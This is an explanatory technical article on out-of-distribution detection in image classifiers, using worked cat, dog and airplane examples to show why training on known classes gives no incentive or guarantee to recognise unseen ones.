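# Why training on known classes alone does not teach a classifier to recognise unknown ones

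## What a classifier learns and what a detector is asked to do

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID); all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). Most research on the task concerns image classifiers, and most of the OOD inputs it uses are pictures of unseen classes, meaning categories that had no examples in training and have no label among the classifier's outputs. Ordinary classifiers rely on a closed-world assumption that test data will come from the same distribution as training data, and this assumption often fails in deployment. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the examples of a food classifier whose users upload selfies and a driving system that should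 hand control to the driver when it meets objects absent from its training data.

Many detectors take a classifier trained only on known classes and use its internal values to flag inputs from unknown ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this approach is misconceived. In their example, a network trained on cats and dogs may confidently label a photograph of an airplane "dog" if the picture happens to contain the features the network uses to tell dogs from cats. Other researchers dispute the conclusion. Because the disagreement concerns particular parts of the network, this section describes those parts first.

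### One photograph through the network

An image classifier receives a photograph of a cat as an array of numbers, x, which record the colour of each pixel. Its layers transform this array in turn, and the last hidden layer outputs a vector h(x), called the features. In ResNet-18, a common small image network, this vector contains 512 numbers. Training, rather than a designer, determines what these numbers represent.

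The final layer then computes one raw score per class, the logit, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

$$z_c = w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c$$

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the cat photograph gets a logit of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". The exponentials are about 54.6 and 2.7, so the probabilities are about 0.95 and 0.05. The two probabilities sum to one for every possible input, including the airplane, so none can be assigned to "neither". They depend only on the difference between the logits, so logits of 14 and 11 would give the same probabilities as 4 and 1.

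Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p(y | x) over all training photographs, where y is the correct label. Our cat contributes −log 0.95, or about 0.05. If the same photograph were labelled "dog", it would contribute about 3.05. Repeated small changes to the weights in every layer lower the average and also change the features. Each term comes from a labelled photograph of a cat or a dog, so none rewards the network for rejecting an airplane.

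### Accept or reject

A detector adds a score S(x) and a threshold to the classifier. If the score reaches the threshold, the detector accepts the input and keeps the classifier's label; otherwise it rejects the input as unknown. *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (Roady, Hayes and colleagues, 2019) writes this as classification with K+1 outcomes, where K is the number of known classes. For the cat-dog network, the outcomes are "cat", "dog" and "unknown". A standard network has no logit for "unknown", so that outcome comes only from the threshold.

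Engineers usually set the threshold using known data alone, for instance so that 95% of held-out cat and dog photographs pass. The detector will then reject about 5% of new cat and dog photographs, but how many airplanes it accepts depends on the airplanes' scores, which were not used to set the threshold.

### Unseen classes and changed appearances

A grainy photograph of a cat, taken at night, differs from the training pictures but still shows a cat. Researchers call this covariate shift. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define it as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the probability of each label given the input, p(y | x), stays the same. Photographs of wolves and airplanes introduce a semantic shift, in which new classes appear and every label the network has is wrong. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution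 Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes. A grainy photograph of an airplane shows both.

The distinction matters because a detector should reject the airplane, but the right response to the grainy cat depends on the application. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, holds that a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions such as medical imaging, where designers may want answers only for inputs that closely match the training data. In most of the literature, though, "OOD" means unseen classes.

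Zhang and colleagues also offer a formal definition of OOD, which they found missing from earlier work. A distribution counts as OOD when practically all its probability lies in a region to which the ID distribution gives practically none. The region consists of pairs of an image and a label. If the ID classes are cats and dogs, no ID pair has the label "airplane", so a distribution of airplanes easily meets the definition. A detector, however, receives the image without the label. Pictures of a wolf and a husky can be almost the same but have different labels, in which case the detector may be unable to separate them even though the definition does.

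The wolf is an example of near OOD and the airplane of far OOD. Genç et al. (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, describe near-OOD samples as semantically or visually closer to the known classes. Where the line falls depends on the benchmark. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of one such benchmark, near-OOD datasets differ from the known data only in their classes, while far-OOD datasets also differ plainly in style. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, version 1.5 sorts by content, counting other everyday objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. For ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues abandoned sorting by meaning and grouped the datasets by how poorly existing detectors performed on them. Near OOD is therefore harder than far OOD on ImageNet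 partly because the groups were defined that way. Closeness to the human eye also doesn't guarantee closeness in the network's features, and the airplane example depends on this mismatch.

### Four common scores

All four scores below run in the same direction: higher means more familiar. Two use the logits and two use the features.

The simplest is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline:

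$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \, p(c \mid x)$$

The intuition is that the top probability tends to be lower on strange inputs than on familiar ones. Our cat scores 0.95.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replace the probability with a quantity from physics, the free energy, and use its negative as the score. In its simplest form:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x) = \log \sum_c e^{z_c}$$

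The intuition here is that familiar inputs produce large logits, so a score should preserve their size. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) points out that softmax normalises that size away. The cat with logits 4 and 1 has an energy score of 4.05. Adding ten to both logits leaves its softmax probability at 0.95 but raises its energy score to 14.05. Liu and colleagues show the effect with two real images run through a CIFAR-10 classifier. A CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number got top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, too close to be useful, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. This single pair illustrates the mechanism but cannot establish how often it helps. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the largest logit minus the energy score. Liu and colleagues argue that the largest logit and the energy score both tend to be high for known inputs, so subtracting one from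 the other discards a useful signal.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, go back one step, to the features. They compute the mean feature vector μ of each class in the training data, and a single covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how widely the features spread around those means in each direction. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

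$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \, -\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

Intuitively, a familiar photograph should land near the centre of the cat cloud or the dog cloud, with distance measured in units of the clouds' spread. The method assumes that each cloud is Gaussian, roughly an ellipsoid that thins out evenly from its centre. Lee and colleagues justify this with the known result that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance produce class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. But features distributed in many other ways are also compatible with a softmax classifier, so using one does not imply that the features are Gaussian.

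Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the assumption on trained networks and found that the features of each class were not normally distributed. Their own score does without it. They scale every feature vector to length one, measure the distance from the test photograph to every training photograph, and take the k-th smallest, with k = 50 on CIFAR-10:

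$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\,\lVert \hat h(x) - \hat h_{(k)} \rVert$$

The hats mark scaled vectors, and the subscript marks the k-th nearest neighbour. A familiar input should have many training examples close by, whatever shape those examples form together.

As written here, all four scores depend on the photograph only through the features h(x), because the logits are computed from those features. If photographs of an airplane and a dog produced the same feature vector, each score would be the same for both. Lee and colleagues' full method partly avoids this by adding scores from earlier layers.

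### Measuring a detector

Papers in this field mainly report two numbers. Both are easiest to follow on a small example, so this section uses ten photographs with invented scores.

| Photograph | Class | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat on a sofa | known | 0.99 |
| Dog on a lead | known | 0.98 |
| Cat at a window | known | 0.97 |
| Wolf in a forest | unseen | 0.96 |
| Dog in the snow | known | 0.90 |
| Airplane on a runway | unseen | 0.80 |
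| Wolf in the dark | unseen | 0.70 |
| Small dog with a cat-like face | known | 0.62 |
| Airplane overhead | unseen | 0.58 |
| Airplane in cloud | unseen | 0.55 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random unseen one. Five known and five unseen photographs make 25 pairs. The first three known photographs each score higher than all five unseen ones, the dog in the snow scores higher than four, and the small dog scores higher than two. The known photograph therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1.0. The calculation uses no threshold, so AUROC measures how well the scores rank the inputs but doesn't determine which threshold to use.

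Unlike AUROC, FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is measured at a single operating point. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold lets through 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only five known photographs, the detector must accept all of them to reach 95%, so the threshold must drop to 0.62 to include the small dog. Three of the five unseen photographs then pass, giving an FPR@95 of 60%. A threshold of 0.90 would have admitted only the wolf among the unseen photographs, but it would have rejected the small dog. A few difficult known inputs can therefore make FPR@95 much worse while AUROC remains fairly good.

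Papers differ on which group counts as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat the OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of known inputs rejected when the detector detects 95% of the unknown ones. For the ten photographs, that would be 40%. AUROC is the same under either convention.

### Where the task came from

The idea that a classifier may decline to answer is much older than deep learning. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to C.-K. Chow in 1957. Chow's rule rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold, which is the same formula as the maximum softmax probability, but its purpose was different. *Classification with Reject Option* separates ambiguity rejection, for inputs whose label is unclear, from novelty rejection, for inputs in regions with little or no training data. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject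 Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction. The small dog with a cat-like face calls for ambiguity rejection because it produces label uncertainty, or doubt about which known label is right. An airplane should instead produce doubt about whether any known label is right.

*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) traces OOD detection to the work on novelty detection that Markou and Singh reviewed in 2003 and to the open-set recognition of Scheirer and colleagues (2013). Open-set recognition requires a classifier to label known classes correctly and to flag everything else. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) extended open-set recognition to deep networks, attributed part of the problem to the "closed nature" of softmax, and proposed a replacement layer, OpenMax, that also estimates the probability that an input is unknown. Yang and colleagues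 regard open-set recognition and OOD detection as the same problem tested in different ways: open-set researchers usually hold out some classes of a single dataset, while OOD researchers bring in other datasets.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the name "out-of-distribution detection". They took ordinary classifiers of images, text and speech that had not been trained for detection, and compared their top softmax probabilities on familiar and unfamiliar data. A network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, which is absurd as a measure of confidence. Yet a randomly chosen real digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about nine times in ten, even though the network had not been trained on noise or rewarded for rejecting it. This raises the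 question of what, if anything, in training on cats and dogs prepares a network for an airplane.

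## What the training objective does and does not determine

Cross-entropy training lowers an average over labelled photographs of known classes. Written for the whole distribution of such photographs, and not just for one training set, the average is

$$L(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{ID}}}\left[-\log f_y(x)\right]$$

Here f_y(x) is the probability that classifier f assigns to label y for input x, and P_ID is the distribution of labelled cat and dog photographs. The average covers only inputs that have positive probability under P_ID (its support), so it does not include photographs of airplanes.

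### Equal loss, different airplanes

If two classifiers, f and g, give identical probabilities for every input in the support, every term of the average is the same for both, so L(f) = L(g). Outside the support, they can differ in any way. For example, f might label every airplane "cat" with 99% confidence, while g gives every airplane 50% "cat" and 50% "dog". If both are confident about nearly all cats and dogs, the maximum softmax probability detects airplanes very well with g but is useless with f. Their losses are still equal. Their accuracy on held-out cats and dogs is also equal, because held-out photographs come from the same distribution as the training set. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them either, since the argument already assumes the complete distribution.

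Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, give a simple example of the problem. Two features, x₁ and x₂, each follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and the label is the sign of x₁, occasionally flipped by noise. The rule with the lowest expected error uses only the sign of x₁. The input (1, 1000) is technically inside the support, because a Gaussian gives some density to every point, but no training set of feasible size would contain anything like it, and its weight in the expected error is negligible. The best rule still treats it as an ordinary positive case.

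Whether that is a mistake depends on what x₂ measures. If the features are medical readings, as van Amersfoort and colleagues suggest, a doctor would want to know about a very abnormal x₂. If x₂ is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. The training data are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine which inputs a detector should flag.

A neural network still produces a definite output for an airplane, and training on cats affects that output because the same weights process both. The loss does not fully determine the output, which also depends on the architecture, the initial weights, the regularisation and when training stops. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) isolates the effect of the training procedure by comparing 56 networks with the same architecture and training set. The architecture alone can also have a strong effect. *Towards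 neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) cites a proof that almost all networks with piecewise linear layers, which include most standard image classifiers, become arbitrarily confident far enough from the training data. The proof is weaker evidence about images than it seems, because pixel values are bounded and "far enough" may be farther than any real picture can be.

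### No output for "neither"

The output format adds a second difficulty. A cat-dog network's two softmax probabilities must sum to one, so the closest it can come to "neither" is an even split. But an even split is also the correct output for a pet that could equally be a cat or a dog.

A one-vs-all classifier can give every known class a low probability, because it trains a separate yes-or-no output for each class (cat or not, dog or not) and the probabilities need not sum to one. *SLOVA* (2022) therefore describes such classifiers as naturally encoding a "none of the above" class. *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers for Predictive Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) attributes a significant part of the overconfidence on unfamiliar data to softmax and reports better results with one-vs-all outputs. But if every training photograph shows a cat or a dog,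 exactly one of the two outputs should be high for each photograph. The training data then contain no example for which "neither" is the correct answer, and the equal-loss argument applies to this loss as it does to cross-entropy.

### The probability a detector needs

An ideal detector would estimate the probability that an input is OOD. Suppose that a share π of the inputs in deployment is OOD. Let p(x) be the density of ID inputs at x and q(x) the density of OOD inputs. Bayes' rule then gives

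$$p(\text{OOD}\mid x)=\frac{\pi\, q(x)}{\pi\, q(x)+(1-\pi)\,p(x)}$$

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) derives the probability that x is ID, which is one minus this quantity, and takes it as the optimal basis for accepting or rejecting an input. If 1% of inputs are OOD and the density at a photograph is a thousand times as high under q as under p, the photograph's probability of being OOD is 10/(10 + 0.99), or about 91%. If the two densities are equal, the probability is 1%, the same as the overall share of OOD inputs.

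Changing π shifts all these probabilities but preserves their order, which depends only on the ratio q(x)/p(x). Bitterwolf and colleagues prove a general form of this result. Because AUROC depends only on the order, it is unaffected by how common unknown inputs are, but that frequency still matters for a decision about a particular photograph.

A cat-dog classifier estimates something else, the probability of "cat" given the input and given that the input is a cat or a dog:

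$$p(\text{cat}\mid x, \text{ID})=\frac{\alpha\, p(x\mid \text{cat})}{\alpha\, p(x\mid \text{cat})+(1-\alpha)\, p(x\mid \text{dog})}$$

where α is the share of cats among the known animals. This fraction contains no q, so it carries no information about what the unknown inputs are like. Nor does it determine p. If we multiply both class densities at x by one millionth, the factor cancels and the fraction stays the same, although the photograph has become a million times rarer among cats and dogs. The classifier estimates how the two class densities compare with each other, while p(x) depends on how large they are.

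The loss also does not fully determine the logits, since adding the same amount to both changes the energy score but not the softmax probabilities. The amount can even differ from one photograph to the next. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) uses this freedom to define a density over inputs from a classifier's logits. Ordinary training leaves the energy score undetermined even on cats and dogs, so any tendency of familiar photographs to score higher must come from how networks represent and learn their logits.

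Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, use the same conditional probability to explain overconfidence. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$p(\text{cat}\mid x,\text{ID})=\frac{p(\text{cat},\text{ID}\mid x)}{p(\text{ID}\mid x)}$$

Hsu and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar input for which the numerator is 0.09 and the denominator is 0.1. Both are low, as they should be, but their quotient is 0.9. A classifier can therefore be correct to give an airplane a 90% probability of being a cat, because that probability assumes, falsely, that the image belongs to a known class. They conclude that without out-of-distribution examples there is "no principled way" to learn the numerator and denominator separately, so one has to make assumptions instead. Their method splits each logit into two parts that are meant to behave like the two probabilities, though they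 acknowledge that this encourages the separation without guaranteeing it.

For a complete answer, Meinke and Hein write the label probability as a mixture of the ID answer and an OOD answer, weighted by how likely the input is to be ID or OOD. They assume that unknown inputs should get an even split over the labels. If a two-label classifier outputs 99.3% "cat" for an airplane with a 10% probability of being ID, the mixture gives "cat" a probability of 0.1 × 0.993 + 0.9 × 0.5, or about 55%. "Cat" is still the preferred label, but its probability is now close to an even split. Computing the mixture requires models of both the ID and OOD densities, which Meinke and Hein train alongside the classifier.

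This problem was recognised before deep networks. *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* (Smyth, 1993) addressed fault monitoring in machinery, where the training data may cover only some of the ways a system can fail. Smyth proposed building a density model of the inputs as well as a classifier, and combining the two through Bayes' rule with prior estimates of how often unknown faults occur.

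### The airplane worked by hand

A model with three features is small enough to show all of this in numbers. The features record whether the object has a pointed shape, a long muzzle and wings. A cat, with its pointed ears, is (1, 0, 0), a dog is (0, 1, 0) and an airplane with a pointed nose is (1, 0, 1). With two classes, softmax reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the logits:

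$$p(\text{cat}\mid x)=\sigma(5x_1-5x_2+w x_3),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Training produces a weight of 5 on a pointed shape and −5 on a muzzle. A cat therefore gets σ(5), or 99.3% "cat", and a dog gets σ(−5), or 0.7%. The weight w on wings is still undetermined.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the gradient of the loss. For w, the gradient is the average over training examples of

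$$\left(p(\text{cat}\mid x)-y\right)x_3$$

where y is 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. No cat or dog has wings, so x₃ is zero in every example and the gradient is exactly zero at every step. Whatever value w had before training, it still has afterwards. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, find the same effect in linear networks trained on squared error. Where the training inputs have no variation, the weights keep their initial values indefinitely, and Advani and Saxe call these directions a "frozen subspace".

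The table gives the probability of "cat" for three possible values of w. It includes a pet with half of each animal's distinguishing features, and a second airplane with a blunt nose.

| Input | Features | w = 0 | w = −5 | w = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0, 0) | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Dog | (0, 1, 0) | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Ambiguous pet | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Pointed airplane | (1, 0, 1) | 99.3% | 50% | 0.7% |
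| Blunt airplane | (0, 0, 1) | 50% | 0.7% | less than 0.1% |

The upper three rows do not change, so the three classifiers have the same loss on any collection of cats, dogs and ambiguous pets, but their outputs for airplanes differ. With w = 0, the pointed airplane gets exactly the same output as a cat, so no threshold on the softmax probability can separate them. With w = −5, it gets 50%, and a threshold of 90% rejects it. The same threshold also rejects the ambiguous pet, a known animal that the classifier is unsure about for a different reason. With w = −10, the classifier is as confident that the airplane is a dog as it is about real dogs.

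A value of w that works for one airplane also fails for another. At w = −5, the classifier gives the blunt airplane 0.7% "cat" and 99.3% "dog", so the detector that rejects the pointed airplane accepts the blunt one.

One-vs-all outputs can give a better result here, but they don't guarantee it. Suppose the cat output is σ(5x₁ − 5x₂) and the dog output is σ(5x₂ − 5x₁). Both outputs are then 50% for the blunt airplane. Another pair, σ(10x₁ − 5) and σ(10x₂ − 5), gives the same outputs as the first on the cat and the dog, and therefore the same loss. But both of its outputs are 0.7% for the blunt airplane, which clearly means "none of the above". Gradient descent starting from zero weights, with equal numbers of cats and dogs, arrives at the first pair. The pointed airplane gets 99.3% "cat" under both pairs.

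### Longer training and weight decay

The 5 in the example also depends on when training stopped. These features separate cats and dogs perfectly, so larger weights always lower the loss a little further. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that the weights of an unregularised logistic regression then keep growing, while their direction converges to the one that separates the classes with the widest margin. In the example, that direction is (1, −1, 0), which gives wings no weight.

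A frozen w of −5 therefore loses its effect as the other weights grow. When they reach 10 and −10, the pointed airplane gets σ(10 − 5), so its probability of "cat" has risen from 50% back to 99.3%. The training loss, which is the only measure that training uses, keeps falling throughout. The convergence is very slow. Starting from zero with small steps of fixed size, gradient descent needs about 145 times as many steps to bring the weight on a pointed shape to 10 as to bring it to 5.

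Weight decay has the same effect much sooner. It adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which pulls every weight towards zero at a rate proportional to its size. On the two useful weights the loss pulls the other way. With λ at about 0.00067 and equal numbers of cats and dogs, the two forces balance at exactly 5 and −5. On w the loss exerts no force, so the decay is unopposed:

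$$w(t)=-5\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

At λt = 1, w has shrunk to −1.84, and the classifier gives the pointed airplane a 95.9% probability of being a "cat" if the other two weights are already in balance. This probability rises to 98.7% at λt = 2 and 99.1% at λt = 3. As λt grows further, the output for the airplane approaches the output for a cat.

Krogh and Hertz (1991) derived this exponential for linear networks in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*. Many sets of weights fit the training data equally well, and weight decay selects the smallest. Krogh and Hertz count this as a benefit because the smallest solution is on average the best one for the task the network is learning. In our example, that task is telling cats from dogs. If we don't know what wings imply about whether something is a cat or a dog, ignoring them is a sensible guess, but it is a poor way to find out whether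 the object is a pet at all.

Weight decay did not destroy a detector, because the initial value of −5 was random. Had it been +5, the network would have given the pointed airplane a 99.995% probability of "cat" from the start, higher than for any real cat. Engineers also usually start networks from small weights, so a random initial value would usually be much closer to zero than −5.

So far wings have reached the final layer as a separate feature, and a detector that measures distances between feature vectors could use them whatever the value of w. The nearest-neighbour score of Sun, Ming and colleagues scales each vector to length one, which turns the pointed airplane into (0.71, 0, 0.71). That is 0.77 from the cat, while a second cat would be at distance zero. But the wings feature can also be lost one layer earlier. Suppose the network computes it from earlier values that are zero for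 all cats and dogs. The weights on those values get no gradient either, so weight decay shrinks them to zero. The airplane's feature vector is then (1, 0, 0), the same as the cat's, so every score computed from the features or the logits is also the same. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call this merging of different inputs "feature collapse".

In real photographs, edges like those of a wing also appear on ears and sofa cushions, so few weights in an image network get a gradient of exactly zero. When a feature varies among known inputs but is unrelated to their labels, like x₂ in van Amersfoort and colleagues' example, the loss itself favours giving it no weight. A network may still retain a great deal of information that its labels don't require, and the derivation doesn't determine how much.

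### Three readings of "cannot"

The claim that a classifier trained on cats and dogs cannot detect airplanes can mean three things. The first is that training gives no incentive to detect them, because treating airplanes differently from pets does not lower the loss. The second is that training gives no guarantee, because a detector built on a classifier with low loss on cats and dogs can still fail. The third is that detection is impossible, meaning that no score computed from such a classifier could separate airplanes from pets.

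The equal-loss argument shows that training gives a classifier no incentive to recognise unknown classes, and it relies only on the loss being an average over known inputs. The table shows that training does not guarantee recognition either, because one of its equal-loss classifiers gives the pointed airplane the score of a perfect cat. One such failure is enough to rule out a guarantee, but proving that recognition is impossible would require showing that every equal-loss classifier fails. The equal-loss argument counts against impossibility, because if f had the lowest loss, so did g, the classifier that gave every airplane an even split.

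Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, write that information from an ordinary classifier "in-principle cannot" be used to decide whether an input is in distribution (ID) or out of distribution (OOD). They argue that the classifier models the probability of a label given the input, that its output is arbitrary for OOD inputs, and that both its outputs and its learned features are conditioned on ID data.

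The reason is sound, but it does not support "in principle". An output can be informative even if the loss does not determine it. The network computes its features for any photograph, and features fitted to cats and dogs may still take unusual values on an airplane. Vernekar and colleagues' criticism of the Mahalanobis score is more specific and more modest. They argue that the score is not guaranteed to work, because it depends heavily on which features the classifier has learned and nothing forces those features to be Gaussian.

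Their own results also fit the modest version better. When they trained on handwritten digits and tested on characters from other alphabets, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.198, far worse than chance. ODIN, which rescales an ordinary classifier's logits and slightly perturbs the input, reached 1.0. The comparison is not quite fair because, as Hsu and colleagues point out, the original ODIN uses OOD examples to tune its settings.

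Li and colleagues make a more careful claim, that a classifier trained only on ID classes "cannot be expected to identify OOD points". This claim is about what one is entitled to assume, and the derivation supports it. They explain that training gives a network no incentive to learn features that do not help it tell the known classes apart. They also argue that detection is not fundamentally difficult, since a dog is easy to distinguish from a truck or a car, and attribute the failure to the question the classifier was trained to answer. Elsewhere they call the whole approach "fundamentally flawed" and its errors irreducible. These stronger claims are about how trained networks behave, so they need evidence from such networks.

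Impossibility results exist, but they depend on more than the absence of unknown classes from training. One applies when an airplane and a cat have identical feature vectors, as in the feature collapse described above. Another applies when ID and OOD inputs overlap, in which case no detector can be perfect. However, *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that a weaker form of learning is possible when the known inputs occupy a convex region that contains no unknown inputs.

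### Known classes that need the wings

The partial success of the classifier with w = −5 was luck. Training itself produces a counterexample to impossibility if we add a third known class, the flying fox, while still leaving airplanes out of the training set. The flying fox is a large fruit bat with a dog-like face, and its three feature values are (0, 1, 1). Dogs and flying foxes differ only in the wings feature, so the classifier must use it to separate them.

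With three classes, each class has its own logit. The following weights separate the known animals:

| Logit | Pointed shape | Long muzzle | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Dog | −2 | 4 | −6 |
| Flying fox | −2 | −2 | 6 |

A cat gets logits of 4, −2 and −2, which give "cat" a probability of 99.5%. The dog and the flying fox also get 99.5% for their own labels. These weights are not an arbitrary choice, because they point in the direction of the widest margin, and gradient descent tends towards that direction in the analysis of Soudry and colleagues.

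The pointed airplane gets a logit of 4 for "cat", −8 for "dog" and 4 for "flying fox", so its probability splits evenly between "cat" and "flying fox", and the highest softmax probability falls from 99.5% to 50%. A threshold of 90% accepts all three known animals and rejects the airplane. The training objective did not reward the network for rejecting it. The network had to learn about wings to separate two known classes, and the airplane combines wings with a pointed shape, which no known class does.

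The counterexample is narrow. The same airplane has an energy score of 4.69, against 4.00 for each known animal, so an energy-based detector would rank it as the most familiar of the four. The blunt airplane, which has wings and neither of the other features, gets logits of 0, −6 and 6, and the classifier labels it a flying fox with a probability of 99.8%. Li and colleagues accept that extensive pre-training over many classes generally improves detection. The flying fox example suggests one reason, which is that distinguishing more known classes requires more features, and some of those features will happen to identify unknown classes too. Which unknown classes benefit depends on which distinctions the labels required.

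## The view that classifier-based detectors answer a different question

In *Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection*, a position paper published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on known classes is the wrong starting point for detecting unknown ones. Earlier critics mostly asked for a better score, a cleaner benchmark or a different kind of model. Detectors that recognise some unknown classes by luck can still be useful, and researchers have proposed many refinements to make them succeed more often. Li and colleagues argue that refinement cannot fix the approach because it is "misspecified", meaning that it estimates the wrong quantity, so estimating that quantity more accurately need not improve detection.

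### Label, features and origin

Uncertainty scores, such as the maximum softmax probability, measure how clearly one known label fits a photograph. Distance scores, such as the Mahalanobis score, measure how unusual the photograph's features are. But a detector is meant to establish whether the photograph came from a different distribution than the training data. The table shows that these properties don't always go together, using invented photographs and a cat-dog network whose training set includes many pictures of both animals together.

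| Photograph | Is the network sure of a label? | Are the features unusual? | Is the class unseen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | yes | no | no |
| Cat and dog together | no | no | no |
| Hairless cat | yes | yes | no |
| Airplane with cat-like features | yes | no | yes |

An uncertainty score wrongly rejects the picture of both animals, and a distance score wrongly rejects the hairless cat. Both scores accept the airplane.

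A measurement can still be useful despite this kind of mismatch. Doctors use thermometers to look for infection, for example, because fever and infection often occur together. How much Li and colleagues' argument matters in practice therefore depends on how often uncertain labels and unusual features fail to coincide with unseen classes.

### Ambiguity and distance rejection

The older work on rejection already treated uncertain labels and unusual inputs separately. Chow's rule, which rejects an input whose top probability is too low, follows from a model that treats rejection as a question of cost. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits this model to his paper of 1970. Suppose a wrong label costs 1 and a rejection costs d. Giving an input its most likely label then has an expected cost of one minus that label's probability, so rejecting the input is cheaper when

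$$\max_c p(c\mid x) < 1-d$$

With d = 0.1, the classifier should reject every input whose top probability is below 90%. This rule minimises expected loss if the probabilities are correct and every input belongs to a known class, but an airplane does not belong to any of the known classes.

Dubuisson and Masson proposed a separate test for such inputs in 1993. Their distance rejection applies a threshold t to the density of the input under all the known classes together:

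$$p(x)=\sum_c \alpha_c\, p(x\mid c) < t$$

where α_c is the share of class c among known inputs. A small example shows how the two rules differ. Suppose a single measurement follows a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both species, averaging −2 for cats and 2 for dogs, and that the species are equally common.

| Measurement | Probability of "dog" | Density p(x) |
|---|---|---|
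| 0 | 50% | 0.054 |
| 2 | 99.97% | 0.20 |
| 10 | almost exactly 100% | 0.0000000000000025 |

Chow's rule with a 90% threshold rejects a measurement of 0, which is equally likely to come from a cat or a dog. It accepts a measurement of 10, and with more confidence than it accepts the average dog measurement. Distance rejection with a threshold of 0.001 accepts 0 and rejects 10.

In this example, a person chose the measurement. Rejecting inputs by distance works only if the measurements place unfamiliar things far from known ones. A deep network learns its own features from the known labels, and nothing in that training favours features that do this.

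### Uncertain images of known classes

A photograph of a cat and a dog together has two correct labels, but an ordinary training set records only one. If annotators pick each animal half the time, the loss is lowest when the network gives each label a probability of 50%. This uncertainty is correct, and more training data of the same kind will not reduce it.

ImageNet contains many photographs with several valid labels. Li and colleagues identified them using human annotations from an earlier study, and examined four ImageNet classifiers and a much larger network, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, pre-trained on internet-scale data. On average, the multi-label images produced much more uncertainty than other ImageNet images. When Li and colleagues compared them with pictures of unseen classes from the ImageNet-OOD dataset (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024), the AUROC was only about 0.6. This figure applies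 to the known images most likely to cause trouble, not to ImageNet as a whole.

In principle, scores that preserve the size of the logits could avoid this error. If a picture of both animals gets logits of 4 and 4, its maximum softmax probability is only 50%, but its energy score is 4.69, higher than the 4.05 for a picture of a cat with logits of 4 and 1. However, the loss does not fix the size of the logits, so training does not ensure this. Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores in general could not separate the multi-label images from images of unseen classes.

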